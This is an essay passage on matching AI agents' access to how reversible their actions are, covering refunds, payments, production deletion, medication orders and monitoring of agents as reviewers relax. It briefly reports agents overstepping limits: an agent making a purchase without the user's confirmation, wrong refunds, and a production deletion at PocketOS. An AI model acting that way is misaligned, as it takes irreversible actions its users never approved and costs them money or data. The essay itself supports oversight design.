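Many office tasks include both reversible and irreversible steps. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ranks agents' actions by how serious a failure would be and how easily someone could correct it. It counts scheduling as low-stakes and lists sending messages, deleting data and making financial transactions as irreversible.

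**Email triage** includes both reversible and irreversible actions. A user can remove a wrong label in a second, but can't recall a sent message once the recipient has read it. Mistakes in filing are harder to detect than to undo, because few people look through mail that an agent has archived. An agent that handles 200 messages a day and misfiles 2% makes four mistakes daily, and one of those messages might be an invoice or a court notice. Leaving labelled messages in the inbox keeps those mistakes visible. Stein notes that one popular package of tools for Google Workspace can send email and manage permissions, so a company that wants an agent only to sort mail has to withhold the other functions.

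**Refunds** are easy to check against a clear policy but hard to recover once paid. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on 26 customer-service tasks for an imaginary airline. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models, although the newest models broke far fewer rules overall. Suppose an agent pays 1,000 refunds a day and overpays 3% of them by $40 on average. The company loses $1,200 a day, which it might accept if the agent saves $4,000 a day in staff time. A cap on each refund limits the loss from one mistake, but the company also needs a cap on the daily total, because an agent that misreads the policy may repeat the error with every customer.

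**Infrastructure changes** can be proposed in writing and reviewed before they are made. The agent edits a configuration file, and a dry run lists what the edit would create, change or destroy. Adding a server is easy to reverse, but replacing a database's storage volume may not be. A reviewer could easily miss the volume replacement in a list of 80 changes, so the program should list destructive changes separately and require approval for each.

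### When one failure is too many

Deleting data in production fails the third condition, and also the fourth if there is no independent backup. If the agent deletes the wrong table, trying again and deleting the right one doesn't restore the lost data.

Payments have similar problems. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Stein found rapid growth in tools for financial transactions, including ones that send cryptocurrency or place trades. A company can check a payment against an invoice before sending it, but getting the money back afterwards often depends on the recipient's willingness to return it.

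A wrong medication dose can look as plausible on the screen as the right one, and the first sign of a mistake may be the patient's reaction. Ordering the correct dose afterwards doesn't remove the wrong one from the patient's body. In industrial control, each action changes the conditions for the next, so an agent that opens the wrong valve makes its second attempt on a plant already in the wrong state. Agents can still help in both fields by drafting orders for a clinician or testing settings in a simulation.

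Most agent actions so far have been low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction have been irreversible, according to an Anthropic study summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. The study also found early adoption of agents in healthcare and finance.

The ratings below are judgements based on the four conditions, and a particular company's systems may differ:

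| Application | Cost of a failure | Checking the result | Undoing it | Suitable access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematics problem in Lean | Computing | Automatic and nearly perfect | Nothing to undo | Everything in a disposable container |
| Program search | Computing | Automatic, if the score is sound | Nothing to undo | Sandbox only |
| Code on a branch | Computing and review time | Tests, which miss some faults | Easy before merging | Write to the branch, but not merge |
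| Email triage | A missed message | Easy if mail stays visible | Easy for labels, impossible for sent mail | Label and draft |
| Refunds | The amount overpaid | Easy with a clear policy | Hard | Pay up to a cap |
| Infrastructure changes | Up to an outage or lost data | List of effects before the change | Varies by change | Propose |
| Production deletion | Up to the whole database | Must happen beforehand | Only from an independent backup | List candidates for deletion |
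| Payments | The amount, or more | Easy for known invoices | Often impossible | Prepare for release by a person |
| Medication orders | Injury or death | Needs a clinician | Impossible once taken | Draft |
| Industrial control | Injury or damage | Partly, in simulation | Often impossible | Read and simulate |

### Splitting one job in two

The entries in the table describe whole jobs, but a company can often give an agent different access for different parts of the same job. Take a database migration, a script that changes how a database stores its data. Suppose a company wants to replace a column of full names with separate columns for first and last names:

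1. The agent receives a copy of the database and a token that works only there. It writes a script, runs it and revises it, and a program restores the copy after every failure.
2. Another program checks that each customer still has a record and that the names match the originals.
3. A person reads a short list of what the script would remove from production.
4. A separate program takes a backup and runs the approved script, using credentials that the agent can't reach.

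The agent may wreck the copy 21 times before it produces a working script, which wastes some computing time. But testing on the copy can miss errors. If the copy contains no customers with only one name, for example, a script that mishandles them would pass.

The company can reduce that risk by splitting the migration again. It adds the new columns and fills them, but keeps the old column for a few weeks while the software uses the new ones. If names are missing from the new columns, the originals are still there. The only irreversible step left is dropping the old column, which takes a single command that a person can read and understand.

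Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in coding sessions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. The agent therefore usually chooses the destructive commands too. If developers divided the work by reversibility instead, the agent would still make most execution decisions, and people would make the few that can't be undone.

### Does the tolerance last?

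These arrangements may become less reliable over time, because the tasks can get harder while the checker stays the same. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code has been working for longer without interruption, and that more ambitious tasks may be one reason. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, a fall in the agent's success rate from 10% to 1% raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 31% to 83%.

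Reviewers also relax over time. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and give it more freedom as they gain experience. Digital Watch reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. Some of this relaxation is reasonable, since a user who has watched hundreds of sessions knows better where the agent goes wrong.

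Permissions also tend to grow. Stein found that tools for taking action, as opposed to reading or analysing, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer drove the increase. The figures show that write access has become common, but they are based on downloads across the whole market, so they don't measure how often a company gave write access to a tool it had introduced for drafting. An email agent that gains permission to send may make as many mistakes as before, but *L* is now the loss from a wrong message to a customer.

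The objection is strongest against safeguards that depend on habit, such as a developer's intention to read every change before merging it. A token that can't write to production keeps that limit until somebody replaces it, however used to the agent people become, and the company can require the same scrutiny for the replacement as for a new application. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because an agent that completes 90% of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

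Checkers need periodic testing too. A company could have an expert examine 200 accepted results each month. If the share of wrong results rose from 1% to 5%, the expert would find about ten errors instead of two. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that agents need more than a person in the loop, and discuss auditing after the fact as well as monitoring and steering during a run. Srikumar, in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argues for monitoring because relying on constraints alone assumes that people can predict the failures. Monitoring suits work on a branch or a copy, where an alarm that comes a minute late loses a minute's work. In production, an alarm that late could not have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.
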